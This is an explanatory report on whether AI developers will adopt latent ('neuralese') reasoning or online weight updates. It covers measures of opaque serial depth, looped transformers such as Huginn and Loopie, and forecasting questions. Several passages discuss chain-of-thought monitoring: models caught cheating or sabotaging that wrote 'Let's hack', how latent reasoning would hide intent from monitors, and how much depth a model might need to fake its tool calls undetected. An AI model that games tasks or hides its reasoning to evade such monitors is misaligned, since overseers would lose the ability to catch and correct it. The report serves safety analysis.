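# Will frontier AI developers adopt latent reasoning or online weight updates? Incentives, forecasts and evidence

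## How models reason in text and why their weights stay fixed

Large language models are neural networks that generate text one small piece at a time. The most capable ones, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, generally work through hard problems by writing out intermediate reasoning in words, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. After a model is released, its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, usually stay the same until the company releases another model.

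Developers could replace reasoning in text with *latent reasoning*, or fixed weights with *online weight updates*. In latent reasoning, a model works through multiple steps in its internal activity without writing them as text. Its strong form, long chains of internal steps that no human can read, is called *neuralese*. Online weight updates change a deployed model's parameters in response to what it encounters in use. Latent reasoning may already be in use. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts a September 2026 news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a limited version of it. Why either change would matter depends on what happens inside a model when it produces a word.

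### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In English, tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but in other languages they tend to be smaller. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German sentence.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list up through a stack of *layers*. Each layer uses its own weights to do arithmetic on the numbers it receives, then passes the result to the layer above. (Weights make up nearly all of a model's *parameters*, and people use the two words almost interchangeably.) The intermediate results, called *activations*, change with the input, while the weights stay the same. One trip up the stack is a *forward pass*, and it produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The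 software uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the next pass on the longer text. The loop stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. The stack usually has 12 to 96 or more layers, according to an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, has 126 layers.

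Nearly all current models are *transformers*, in which each layer uses a mechanism called attention to mix in information from earlier tokens. The layer computes a *key* and a *value* for every token. It then compares a *query* from the current token with the keys of earlier tokens, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value it adds. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the layer processing "it" draws heavily on "chicken" and "road". The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the serving software stores them for each layer in a *key-value cache*. Without this cache, the model would have to redo all of the attention computation for each new token, according to the online tutorial *KV cache & hybrid attention*.

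A standard transformer can't reason privately in its cache indefinitely, even though the cache is a large store of activations that persists from token to token and that nobody reads. Each layer's keys and values are computed from the output of the layer beneath, so information in the cache moves forward along the text and up the stack, never back down. A result computed at layer 100 on one token is available to layer 101 on the next token, but not to layer 1. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that the only way to get information from the upper layers back to the lower ones is to write a token and read it in again.

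### Why a hard problem needs written steps

The number of layers in a model limits how many steps it can compute in sequence before producing a token. A model with 126 layers gets 126 rounds of computation per token, however long the prompt. Each round can do a huge amount of arithmetic in parallel, so the limit mainly affects problems in which each step needs the result of the previous one, rather than problems that split into independent parts.

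Iterated squaring is an example of a calculation that seems to need many steps in sequence. You square 3, divide by 101 and keep the remainder, then do the same to the remainder. The sequence runs 9, 81, 97, 16, 54. A model might well manage these five squarings in one pass. Several thousand squarings with a very large divisor would probably take more sequential steps than one pass allows, because computer scientists conjecture that there is no general way to skip ahead. A model can get past this limit by writing down intermediate results. Once it has written "97", that number enters the next pass at the first layer, and every layer can process it. If a model with 126 layers writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, its longest chain of computation can run through about 1.26 million layers instead of 126. That many tokens is ordinary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers,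 gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the argument precise in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, if it answers without writing out steps, can solve only problems in AC⁰, roughly those that a very shallow circuit of logic gates can solve. With T written steps, the same kind of transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model is still limited to AC⁰.

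They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition is easy to do in parallel, but the other three (composing permutations, iterated squaring and computing a logic circuit's output) probably aren't. On those three, models without a chain of thought either needed many layers or failed, while models with one succeeded with any number of layers above a small minimum.

The theorem describes what some setting of the weights could compute as inputs grow without limit, so it does not give the limit for a particular model. A model with a hundred layers can do a good deal of computation before it has to write anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore proposes a measure called *opaque serial depth*, the longest run of consecutive computing steps that a model can make without passing through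 readable text. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the paper calculates upper bounds ranging from 4,490 elementary operations for the smallest model examined to 11,662 for the largest. Using a slightly different definition, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that the depth of openly released models has grown only slowly in recent years. Developers have instead added serial steps by having models write longer reasoning.

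The architecture forces information through tokens, but that doesn't guarantee that humans can understand the text, since a model could in principle use the tokens as a private code. Korbak and colleagues attribute the text's readability to the first stage of training, in which models learn to imitate human writing and so pick up the habit of using words roughly as people do. Later training could erode that habit, because it rewards correct answers whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning.

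### Training, release and the fixed checkpoint

Weights get their values during training. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. Jurafsky and Martin list three further stages. Developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. The last stage trains models to reason at length before answering.

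Then the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*, and stops adjusting them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Everyone who selects a given model afterwards runs the same checkpoint, copied across many machines. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model name refers to one fixed snapshot, Anthropic does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, and an improved version ships under a new one. Some providers let a customer train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that specialises the shared model, but that is a separate training job and does not change the shared weights.

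The software around a model can change while its name and weights stay the same. Anthropic says that updates to the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks tokens occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. A model's answers can therefore change from one week to the next without any online weight update.

Developers have practical reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. New training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, observes that if every piece of user feedback altered the weights, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist, and well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training eventually. Fixed weights also mean that the model a developer tests is the same one it releases.

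An assistant can greet a returning user by name and recall last month's project without any change to its weights. It uses *text memory*, in which the software saves notes or past conversations in a database, finds the relevant ones later and adds them to the model's input along with the new request. The model reads them like any other text. Only the context and the activations change, as Jurafsky and Martin say of prompting in general, and anything the model picked up in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends unless it has been saved. The Transformer article compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin.

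A rough way to tell whether an assistant has learned through its notes or its weights is to delete the notes. If it goes back to behaving as it did on the first day, the learning was in the text. Such notes also don't increase how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Sheffield and colleagues count a model that saves textual memories, or summarizes a long task in writing and continues from the summary, as no deeper than a single forward pass, because everything it carries forward is in text. Memories stored as raw activations would be different, since each could build on the last without any text in between.

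### A coding assistant after six months

Suppose a firm uses an ordinary coding assistant from January to the end of June. An engineer reports that invoices fail on the last day of the month. The assistant writes a page or two of reasoning about which function rounds the date, what else depends on that function and whether the failing test is wrong. Then it proposes a fix and saves a note that this team stores all times in UTC. By June the file of notes is long and engineers have to explain much less to the assistant, but its weights are exactly the same as they were in January.

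If the developer switched the assistant to latent reasoning and changed nothing else, the assistant could receive the same report and produce the same fix with little or no text in between. A reviewer could still read the code and the commands the assistant ran. But the assistant's reasoning, including whether it considered switching off the failing test and why it decided as it did, would be in activations that the reviewer cannot read.

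Korbak and colleagues note that models caught cheating on a task or sabotaging it had often written their intent in the chain of thought, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack", and that an automated monitor can catch more by reading the reasoning than by watching actions alone. The usual training helps because it rewards the final answer and does not grade the reasoning directly, which creates less pressure to produce reasoning that merely looks acceptable. But the text is an incomplete record. A model can already do some of its reasoning in activations, harmless-looking text can omit the part that matters, and some damaging actions take hardly any reasoning. OpenAI shows customers a summary instead of the raw reasoning, so losing the readable text would first affect the developer's own monitoring.

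Suppose instead that the assistant still writes out its reasoning, but its weights change slightly each time an engineer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. By June the UTC convention is in the weights, along with everything else the assistant has picked up, and deleting the notes no longer removes it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a similar case, in which evaluators have checked before release that the assistant refuses to write malware. Over the following months, some users object to refusals, saying that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, the assistant becomes more willing to comply, even though nobody has attacked it. The January test report then describes a model that is no longer in use.

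The case is hypothetical, and the Initiative wrote in January 2026 that learning of this kind had not yet arrived at scale in frontier models. But the mechanism behind it is ordinary. The training that makes a model refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so an update aimed at one can disturb the other. Weights are also harder to repair than a text memory, because a bad note can be deleted in a moment but nobody has a reliable way to remove a single bad lesson from weights.

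The firm could get either change without the other, so a developer's adoption of latent reasoning is weak evidence of whether it updates weights in use. If the firm got both, an engineer who noticed in June that the assistant had grown careless could not assume that January's test results still applied, and would have no written reasoning to search for the cause.

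## Stating the question so that it can be settled

Whether a developer has adopted latent reasoning depends on the definition. Suppose a leading model runs each token through its layers twice before it writes the next one. This counts as latent reasoning under one published definition, but falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 8 under a second and about 80 under a third. Under a fourth, the answer may depend on a setting that only the developer can see. Most of these definitions measure how long a model can compute without writing anything readable, but they use different units and set different thresholds.

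### Counting heavy operations

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a threshold that later writers have borrowed. In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, he asks whether the first AI system to speed up AI progress thirtyfold will "primarily use text". A system meets this definition if it uses at least a million serial operations to generate an answer, and every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through words or pieces of words that at least some people can understand. Only matrix multiplications, convolutions and similarly heavy steps count as operations. The text does not have to describe the reasoning faithfully.

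The second condition can mislead anyone who reuses the test. GPT-3 performs about 400,000 operations when it writes 1,000 tokens, so under the test it does not "primarily use text", even though it does no latent reasoning beyond what every transformer does. Only the 100,000 limit matters for the question of whether developers are abandoning text.

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, lowers that limit to 10,000, on the grounds that 100,000 is already a very long way from current practice. Its example is Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model with 94 layers. At five heavy operations per layer, one forward pass makes 470. If the model fed its activations back into itself without writing anything, 21 passes would come to 9,870 operations and the 22nd would cross the lower line. The 213th would cross Roger's. (Roger counts four operations per layer,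 which moves the crossings to the 27th and 266th passes.)

A developer that replaced the whole chain of thought with latent steps would exceed both limits, since a thousand such steps in this model would take 470,000 operations. The choice of limit matters only for designs that run a few dozen to a couple of hundred passes between words.

### Counting circuit steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on how a layer is defined. To calculate opaque serial depth, they treat the model as a circuit of elementary operations, each with at most two inputs, and count the steps on its longest unreadable path. Adding a thousand numbers takes about ten steps, because the circuit adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on.

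This makes it possible to compare architectures before anyone builds them. For an ordinary transformer with L layers and activations D numbers wide, working on T tokens, depth grows as L × (log T + log D), so a longer text adds little depth. If the model replaces its written reasoning with a chain of latent steps, its depth is multiplied by the number of steps. If it can also store activations in a memory that persists between queries, read them back, process them further and store the result, L, D and T no longer limit its depth.

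The calculation depends heavily on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to the user. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, decide it by how the model was trained. Their version, *NLS depth*, treats a written token as a break in the path if the model learned to produce such tokens by imitating human-readable material, and the developer has neither added new outputs without human meanings nor retrained the model to use its tokens as a different kind of data, such as an encoding of its activations. Invented tokens and blends of several tokens therefore don't break the path.

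Under this rule, ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change NLS depth, so the depth can stay low even if training turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this so that a company can calculate the depth before it trains the model. Roger's test would catch such a case because it requires the text to make sense to somebody.

For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a context of S tokens, they give this approximation, rounding each logarithm up:

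NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

A model with 120 layers, a width of 16,384 and a context of 131,072 tokens comes to 120 × (56 + 17 + 17), or 10,800. This conventional design already exceeds 10,000, so these figures should not be compared with Roger's or Aether's limits. They are not comparable with each other either. Google's small Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954 by Redwood's method, 4,490 by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' hand calculation and 5,728 by their automatic calculator. By Roger's count, its 26 layers make 104 heavy operations. Sheffield and colleagues sensibly suggest that a company with a secret architecture should report its depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both.

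Another weakness of a threshold based on circuit steps is that it counts operations that can't be doing any reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 steps come from a repeated normalisation routine that handles 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. A count of heavy operations would exclude the routine, so heavy operations seem better for setting a fixed limit, and circuit depth seems better for comparing models.

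### What the prediction markets ask

Two markets on the prediction site Manifold instead concern the design itself. The rules of *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space to reason* require the model to produce a latent vector and then process it again with the same weights at least once, with no natural-language tokens in between. A model that mixes latent and written reasoning can qualify, but work inside "a single forward pass" doesn't count because every language model does that.

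*By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* sets a stricter standard ("SOTA" means state of the art). The architecture must allow an activation to pass through some part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without turning into something discrete, such as a token. A connection that carries continuous activations back to earlier layers counts even if the model also writes text, but recurrence through tokens does not, even if nobody can understand the tokens.

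Other markets are about readability. Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* depends mainly on whether humans can follow the model's thinking, and its creator would probably count reasoning in a mixture of text, images and video. In *Will top open-weight LLMs in 2025 reason opaquely?*, a string of nonsense tokens counted as opaque reasoning. A model that came to reason in a private code would therefore count in this last market but not in the one about arbitrary loops.

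### A looped model at twice the usual depth

A *looped transformer* shows the differences clearly. It passes each token through some of its layers several times before writing the next token. If an ordinary frontier model has 120 layers, a looped model could reach twice that depth by running 120 layers twice or 60 layers four times. Either way, each token goes through the equivalent of 240 layers, or 1,200 heavy operations at five per layer.

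| Test for adoption | Verdict on the looped model |
|---|---|
| More than 100,000 heavy operations without readable text | No, by a factor of 83 |
| More than 10,000 heavy operations without readable text | No, by a factor of 8 |
| Same weights process a latent vector again before any text | Yes, unless the judge treats all the loops as one forward pass |
| An activation can loop an arbitrary number of times | No if the number of loops is fixed; arguably yes if it is adjustable |
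| Humans cannot follow the model's thinking | No, while the chain of thought stays readable |
| Opaque serial depth | No threshold; about twice the ordinary model's depth |

The "yes" in the third row depends more on a design choice than on how much reasoning is hidden. An ordinary model with 240 separate layers would be just as deep, and nobody would say it had adopted latent reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, by the same author as the Aether post, accepts the argument that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once.

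But loops make it easier to add depth later. The post quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind NLS depth, who worried that a developer might have a "dial" set low for now that it could easily turn up. With a 120-layer block, each loop adds 600 heavy operations, so the 17th loop would cross the 10,000 line and the 167th would cross Roger's. The fourth row of the table depends on whether such a dial exists. An outsider who sees only the finished product can't tell, and the market's rules don't help much, because a cap on loops suggests a "no" but the rule about activations that return to earlier layers suggests a "yes".

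### When loops share a cache

The figure of 1,200 operations assumes that the model starts again from its first layer for each token, using nothing from higher layers except the token it has just written. A looped model meets this assumption if it stores separate keys and values for each loop, so that the first loop on a new token reads only what the first loop stored for earlier tokens. But *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that separate storage multiplies the size of the key-value cache by the number of loops, which gives developers a reason to share one cache across loops.

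In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) gave each token in their looped model, Huginn, a fixed number of cache slots and let later loops overwrite the entries of earlier ones. With 16 slots, the 17th loop replaces what the first loop stored. Even with four slots, the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, did not fall.

Sharing slots lets a later loop pass results to an earlier one. If the 60-layer block that runs four times has two slots, the third loop overwrites the first loop's entries, and the fourth overwrites the second's. When the model starts on the next token, its first loop reads keys and values from the previous token's third loop. An intermediate result has then passed from loop 3 to loop 1 without anyone being able to read it. It can go through two more loops and pass to the following token in the same way.

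Each token therefore adds two loops, or 600 heavy operations, to the longest opaque path. The path starts at 1,200 operations and passes 10,000 at the 16th token and 100,000 at the 166th. The model still writes a word at every step, but the words could be filler. Sheffield and colleagues likewise conclude that with a cache shared across depths, NLS depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

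This shows that a path exists, but not that a model uses it. Geiping and colleagues turned on cache sharing in Huginn, which had not been trained with it, so nothing had rewarded the model for passing results along that path. Training with a shared cache might reward it for doing so. Geiping and colleagues also tried a more direct path, starting each token from the final hidden state of the previous one, which saved the model one or two loops on average. The design in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) has such a link built in. It feeds the last latent "thought" after one word into the computation for the next.

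A question about latent reasoning should therefore limit the longest path through a whole answer, because a limit per token would miss all of these designs. Company statements can be ambiguous on this point. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of the "computation graph" of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, without specifying whether he meant the depth for one token or for an entire answer.

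### How low a limit would have to be

All these limits rest on the hope that a model with too little depth to plan something dangerous in private will have to plan it in writing. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, doubts that a limit in the hundreds achieves this. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes him as saying that the circuit complexity experts he had consulted so far agreed that a bound on depth is of little use unless it is "very low". He calls a bound in the hundreds "a fake bound", which the post takes to mean hundreds of layers. If that is right, the depth of the 240-layer looped model offers no reassurance, and that of an ordinary 120-layer model offers little.

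The mathematics gives some idea why. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, if some widely believed conjectures are true, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's size cannot solve certain planning problems. Like Li and colleagues' theorem, this result describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't settle whether the plan a model would need to fool a particular monitor takes 500 steps or 50,000.

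The few available measurements also suggest that modest increases matter. The post cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles a model's *no-text time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time without a chain of thought. If that relationship held, doubling the layers would lengthen the horizon about sixfold. The post's author, who worked on the estimate, warns that the experiments had several confounding factors and expects loops to add less than separate layers would. The author also guesses that twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a model to work out a robust way of faking its tool calls, but that 10 or 20 times might be enough. Starting from a 120-layer model, that would be 6,000 to 12,000 heavy operations. If this guess is right, Roger's figure of 100,000 is much too generous, and the danger begins at roughly 10,000.

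Depth can still be useful as a measure. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that ordinary scaling would raise NLS depth by about 22 percent a year, so a developer that doubled it with loops would get three or four years of growth in one release. Irving objects to treating a depth as safe because it is below some threshold.

A forecaster would do best to ask two questions. The first is whether a leading model processes a latent state again with the same weights before it writes the next token, or carries such a state over to the next token. A yes would indicate a developer's first step. The second is whether the longest opaque path through a whole answer exceeds 10,000 heavy operations, which is a reasonable threshold for neuralese. For the looped model with separate caches, the answer is yes to the first question and no to the second. With the shared cache described above, the answer to both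 is yes once the model's output reaches 16 tokens.

### A ladder of weight updates

With online weight updates, the difficulty is that developers can change a model after release in several ways, and some of them are routine. It helps to arrange these as a ladder:

1. Periodic new releases. The developer trains a new checkpoint, perhaps partly on users' conversations, tests it and ships it.
2. Frequent shared updates. The developer keeps training the model on data from its use and sends the new weights to everybody every few hours or days.
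3. Adapters per customer. A customer orders an adapter trained on data of its choice, which then stays fixed.
4. Live updates per user. Weights belonging to one person or organisation change automatically as they use the model, and the changes last.
5. Temporary updates within a session. The model adjusts its weights while it works through a long document or a hard problem, then discards the changes.

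The second and fourth rungs count as a departure from fixed weights. The first does not, even if all the new training data came from users, because the model in use stays the same until the developer replaces it. The third doesn't count either, because the adapter stays the same until the customer orders another training job. If the adapter kept learning from the customer's work without a new order, it would belong on the fourth rung. The coding assistant whose weights change each time an engineer accepts or rejects a suggestion also belongs there.

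The first two rungs have to differ in how often users receive new weights. A new model name can't separate them, because a developer could name each day's checkpoint by its date. One workable rule is that new weights trained on recent use must reach users at least once a week for a month. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but they exclude both a monthly release and a single emergency patch.

Temporary updates change a deployed model's parameters in response to what it encounters, so they are literally online weight updates. A question about continual learning should still leave them out, because the changes don't last. They matter more for the question about latent reasoning, because some of them could count as it. Sheffield and colleagues count weight updates made *during* an answer towards NLS depth, because the weights can then carry unreadable results from one step of reasoning to the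 next. They don't count training that happens between answers, which they regard as an outer process that the company runs on the model. They are most worried about versions in which the developer has trained the model to make its own updates useful, and concede that a reasonable definition might exempt the simplest kind.

Memory needs to be classified in the same way. Saved notes count as neither latent reasoning nor online weight updates, but saved activations count as latent reasoning because they add to opaque depth.

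### Whose model, and on what evidence

Forecasters who agree on the definition of the technique can still disagree about what counts as adoption. The market about arbitrary loops counts a model that a company is known to use internally for real work, such as automating research, but not one that it only tests. The market about following a model's thinking requires the model to have millions of users. The choice matters because leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. A forecast about loss of oversight should include internal use, since a model that does a laboratory's research could do harm without reaching a customer, but a forecast of what software firms will be able to buy should exclude it.

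The choice of developers matters as much. Adoption by one company would settle a question about "at least one" leading model, but not the related market, *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?*. The market about reusing weights resolves on whichever model its creator judges best in the month of resolution, so adoption by the second-best developer would not count. Naming the companies in advance avoids this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be the obvious minimum. The leading Chinese developers would get a separate question, because their open weights make the answer much easier to check.

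For closed models, the evidence is often thin. Roger planned to settle his question with "speculations" about architectures. The market on open-weight models was to be settled with links to results on two standard reasoning benchmarks. That standard is much firmer but only practical when outsiders can run and inspect the model. The evidence about Astra falls between the two. According to Fortune (2026), The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, and OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep the reasoning legible. This is good evidence that the answer to the first of the two questions above is yes, but it doesn't include the number of loops or the arrangement of the cache, so it can't settle the second. Redwood Research has asked companies to publish externally verified information about their architectures, which would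 settle it.

Online weight updates may be easier to detect in a public product, because any customer can delete the product's saved notes and check what it still remembers. Outsiders can't run that test on a model used only inside a company, so a question that resolves "no" whenever proof is missing would partly measure how secretive developers are. A better question would include a third outcome, "not established", and specify in advance what would count as proof: a statement by the developer about the specific technique, a technical report, or confirmation from an outside evaluator with access to the model's design.

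## How latent reasoning works and how far it has scaled

Researchers have tried two main ways of letting a model reason without writing out its steps. One, hidden-state feedback, feeds the model's final activations back in as the next input, where a word would normally go. The other, the looped transformer, repeats some of the model's layers for each token. Published tests of hidden-state feedback have mostly used models of 4 billion parameters or fewer. Looped transformers have reached 54 billion parameters, but the biggest run only two loops, so they are little deeper than ordinary models.

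### Coconut: a hidden state in place of a word

The best-known version of hidden-state feedback is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024). An ordinary model uses its last hidden state, the final activations of each pass, to choose the next token. In Coconut, a marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, where it uses each last hidden state directly as the next input instead of choosing a token. After a set number of these "continuous thoughts", another marker switches the model back to words. With six thoughts, an intermediate result can go through all the model's layers about seven times before the model writes anything.

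The model has to learn this from written solutions. For a solution with three steps, the model first learns to write all three. In the next stage of training, two continuous thoughts replace the first step and the rest stays in words. Later stages replace the second step and then the third in the same way, until only the answer is in words. The training loss measures only how well the model predicts the words after the thoughts, so the thoughts can hold whatever makes those words easier to predict.

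Hao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of linked facts.

| How the model learned | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
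| Coconut's stages, no thoughts | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Coconut's stages, blank "pause" tokens as thoughts | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |

Almost all of the gain on ProsQA came from the training schedule, since a model that went through the same stages without continuous thoughts (fourth row) did nearly as well. Hao and colleagues also found signs that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, like a search that explores many branches before committing to one. That may well be true, but the puzzles evidently don't require it. Continuous thoughts do seem to help on GSM8K, where they score 10 points higher than blank tokens. They score 9 points lower than written reasoning there, but use about a third as many tokens.

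Coconut is hard to scale for two reasons. First, training depends on having written reasoning steps to replace gradually. Without them, the model learned nothing useful from its thoughts, as the last row of the table shows. Second, training is slow. Training can normally process every token of a text in parallel because the text already exists, but each continuous thought depends on the one before it, so *n* thoughts take *n* + 1 passes in sequence. More recent work has applied Coconut to bigger models, though not very big ones. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces it on Llama3-1B and Qwen3-4B.

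In a milder variant, the model still writes its reasoning in words, but the previous token's final hidden state is mixed into the input for the next token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes a "full-bandwidth transformer" from August 2026 that works this way. A 1-billion-parameter base model with this design wrote shorter reasoning on a maths benchmark without losing accuracy. The shortening disappeared after instruction tuning, so it may not matter for the kind of model that companies sell.

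### Huginn: the same layers again

A looped transformer avoids both of Coconut's obstacles. It learns from ordinary text, so it needs no worked solutions, and it can train on all the tokens of a text in parallel because only the loops have to run in sequence.

Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter model from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, has three parts. A *prelude* of two layers, P, turns the input text x into an internal representation e. A *core* of four layers, R, then updates a state s over and over. After r loops, a *coda* of two layers, C, turns the final state into probabilities p for the next token:

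e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

The starting state, s₀, is random noise. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) reports that some other looped models start from e instead. With 32 loops, the eight stored layers give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The representation e goes into every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which improves a guess through repeated small corrections and has to use the data for each one. If the core received e only once, its result would depend on its starting state. Starting from noise pushes the core towards reaching the same answer from any starting state.

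During training, Huginn ran a random number of loops, averaging 32 but occasionally many more. Training normally works backwards through every step of the computation to find out how each weight contributed to the error, which requires storing the activations from every step. Geiping and colleagues ran all the loops forwards but worked backwards through only the last few. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026), which follows their method, gives the limit as eight. With this *truncated backpropagation*, a 60-loop step takes no more memory than a 10-loop one. The core and prelude still learn, because every loop uses the core's weights and receives the prelude's output.

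Because the model was trained with many different loop counts, its operator can choose how many loops to run each time it is used. Raschka gives 8, 32 and 64 as examples. At the highest loop count Geiping and colleagues tested, each token took as much computation as in an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model. Huginn can also stop looping on a token once two successive loops give almost the same prediction.

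Training the model took three attempts. In the first large run, each loop made the hidden states of different tokens more alike until the model had the same state for every token. In the second, the model recovered from this but learned to ignore the incoming state, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. The third run used a different arrangement of normalisation steps and a lower learning rate, and it worked. These problems had not shown up in small models.

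Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin that passed through the core only once. After 180 billion tokens, the twin solved 1.8 percent of GSM8K problems and Huginn solved 9.0 percent. By the end of training, at 800 billion tokens, Huginn solved 34.8 percent, but 0 percent when limited to one loop, so its score clearly depended on looping. The comparison with the twin favors Huginn, though, because looping made its training use about as much computation per token as training a 32-billion-parameter model. OLMo 2, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, used roughly the same total computation to train on five times as many tokens, and it scored 62 percent on the same test. This result gives no sign that looping saves computation, but it doesn't prove that looping wastes it, because OLMo 2 had better data and Huginn's training recipe was largely untested.

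More loops helped only up to a point, which depended on the task. On a set of school science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when given only the question, after about 20 with one worked example, and after about 32 with 25 or more examples. So extra loops seem most useful when the input contains a lot of information to combine.

### Ouro and Loopie: larger models, fewer loops

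Ouro, a model that ByteDance researchers released in 2025, loops through all of its layers. The 2.6-billion-parameter version passes each token through its 48 layers four times. It did about as well as much larger ordinary models on reasoning tests, but those models were trained on different data, so it was hard to tell how much the looping contributed.

In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison. They trained three models on the same 310 billion tokens: a 1.4-billion-parameter model of Ouro's design with four loops, an ordinary model of the same size, and an ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the looped model scored 83.3 percent, against 69.1 for the small ordinary model and 82.8 for the large one. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 59.3, against 57.3 and 67.9. The looped model therefore matched a model almost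 three times its size in maths ability, but not in general knowledge. It also took 1.4 times as much compute to train as the larger model.

Other work has found the same split. *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports that Saunshi and colleagues showed in 2025 that a block of *k* layers looped *L* times nearly matches an ordinary model with *k* × *L* layers on reasoning tasks. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that looped models do much worse than ordinary ones on memorisation. This makes sense because looping adds computation but no weights in which to store facts.

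Two projects from the summer of 2026 tried to make looping worthwhile at a larger scale. Both used *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced Loopie, a model with 20 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active for each token. Loopie runs each layer twice before moving on to the next. The paper compared it with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model whose training steps took the same amount of time. Loopie fell behind at first, overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion training tokens and was still ahead at 800 billion. The looped design also did better at four smaller sizes.

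The comparison allows the same amount of time, but Gao and colleagues estimate that Loopie performs about 1.4 times as much computation per token. It keeps up because it stores fewer layers, which frees memory for larger batches and makes the hardware run more efficiently. A developer with the same machines would benefit from this, but the advantage is partly an engineering result and might shrink on other hardware. The finished model scored 83.75 percent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, matching Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking after far less pretraining. Loopie also went through an unusual post-training process, so that score is weak evidence about the effect of loops.

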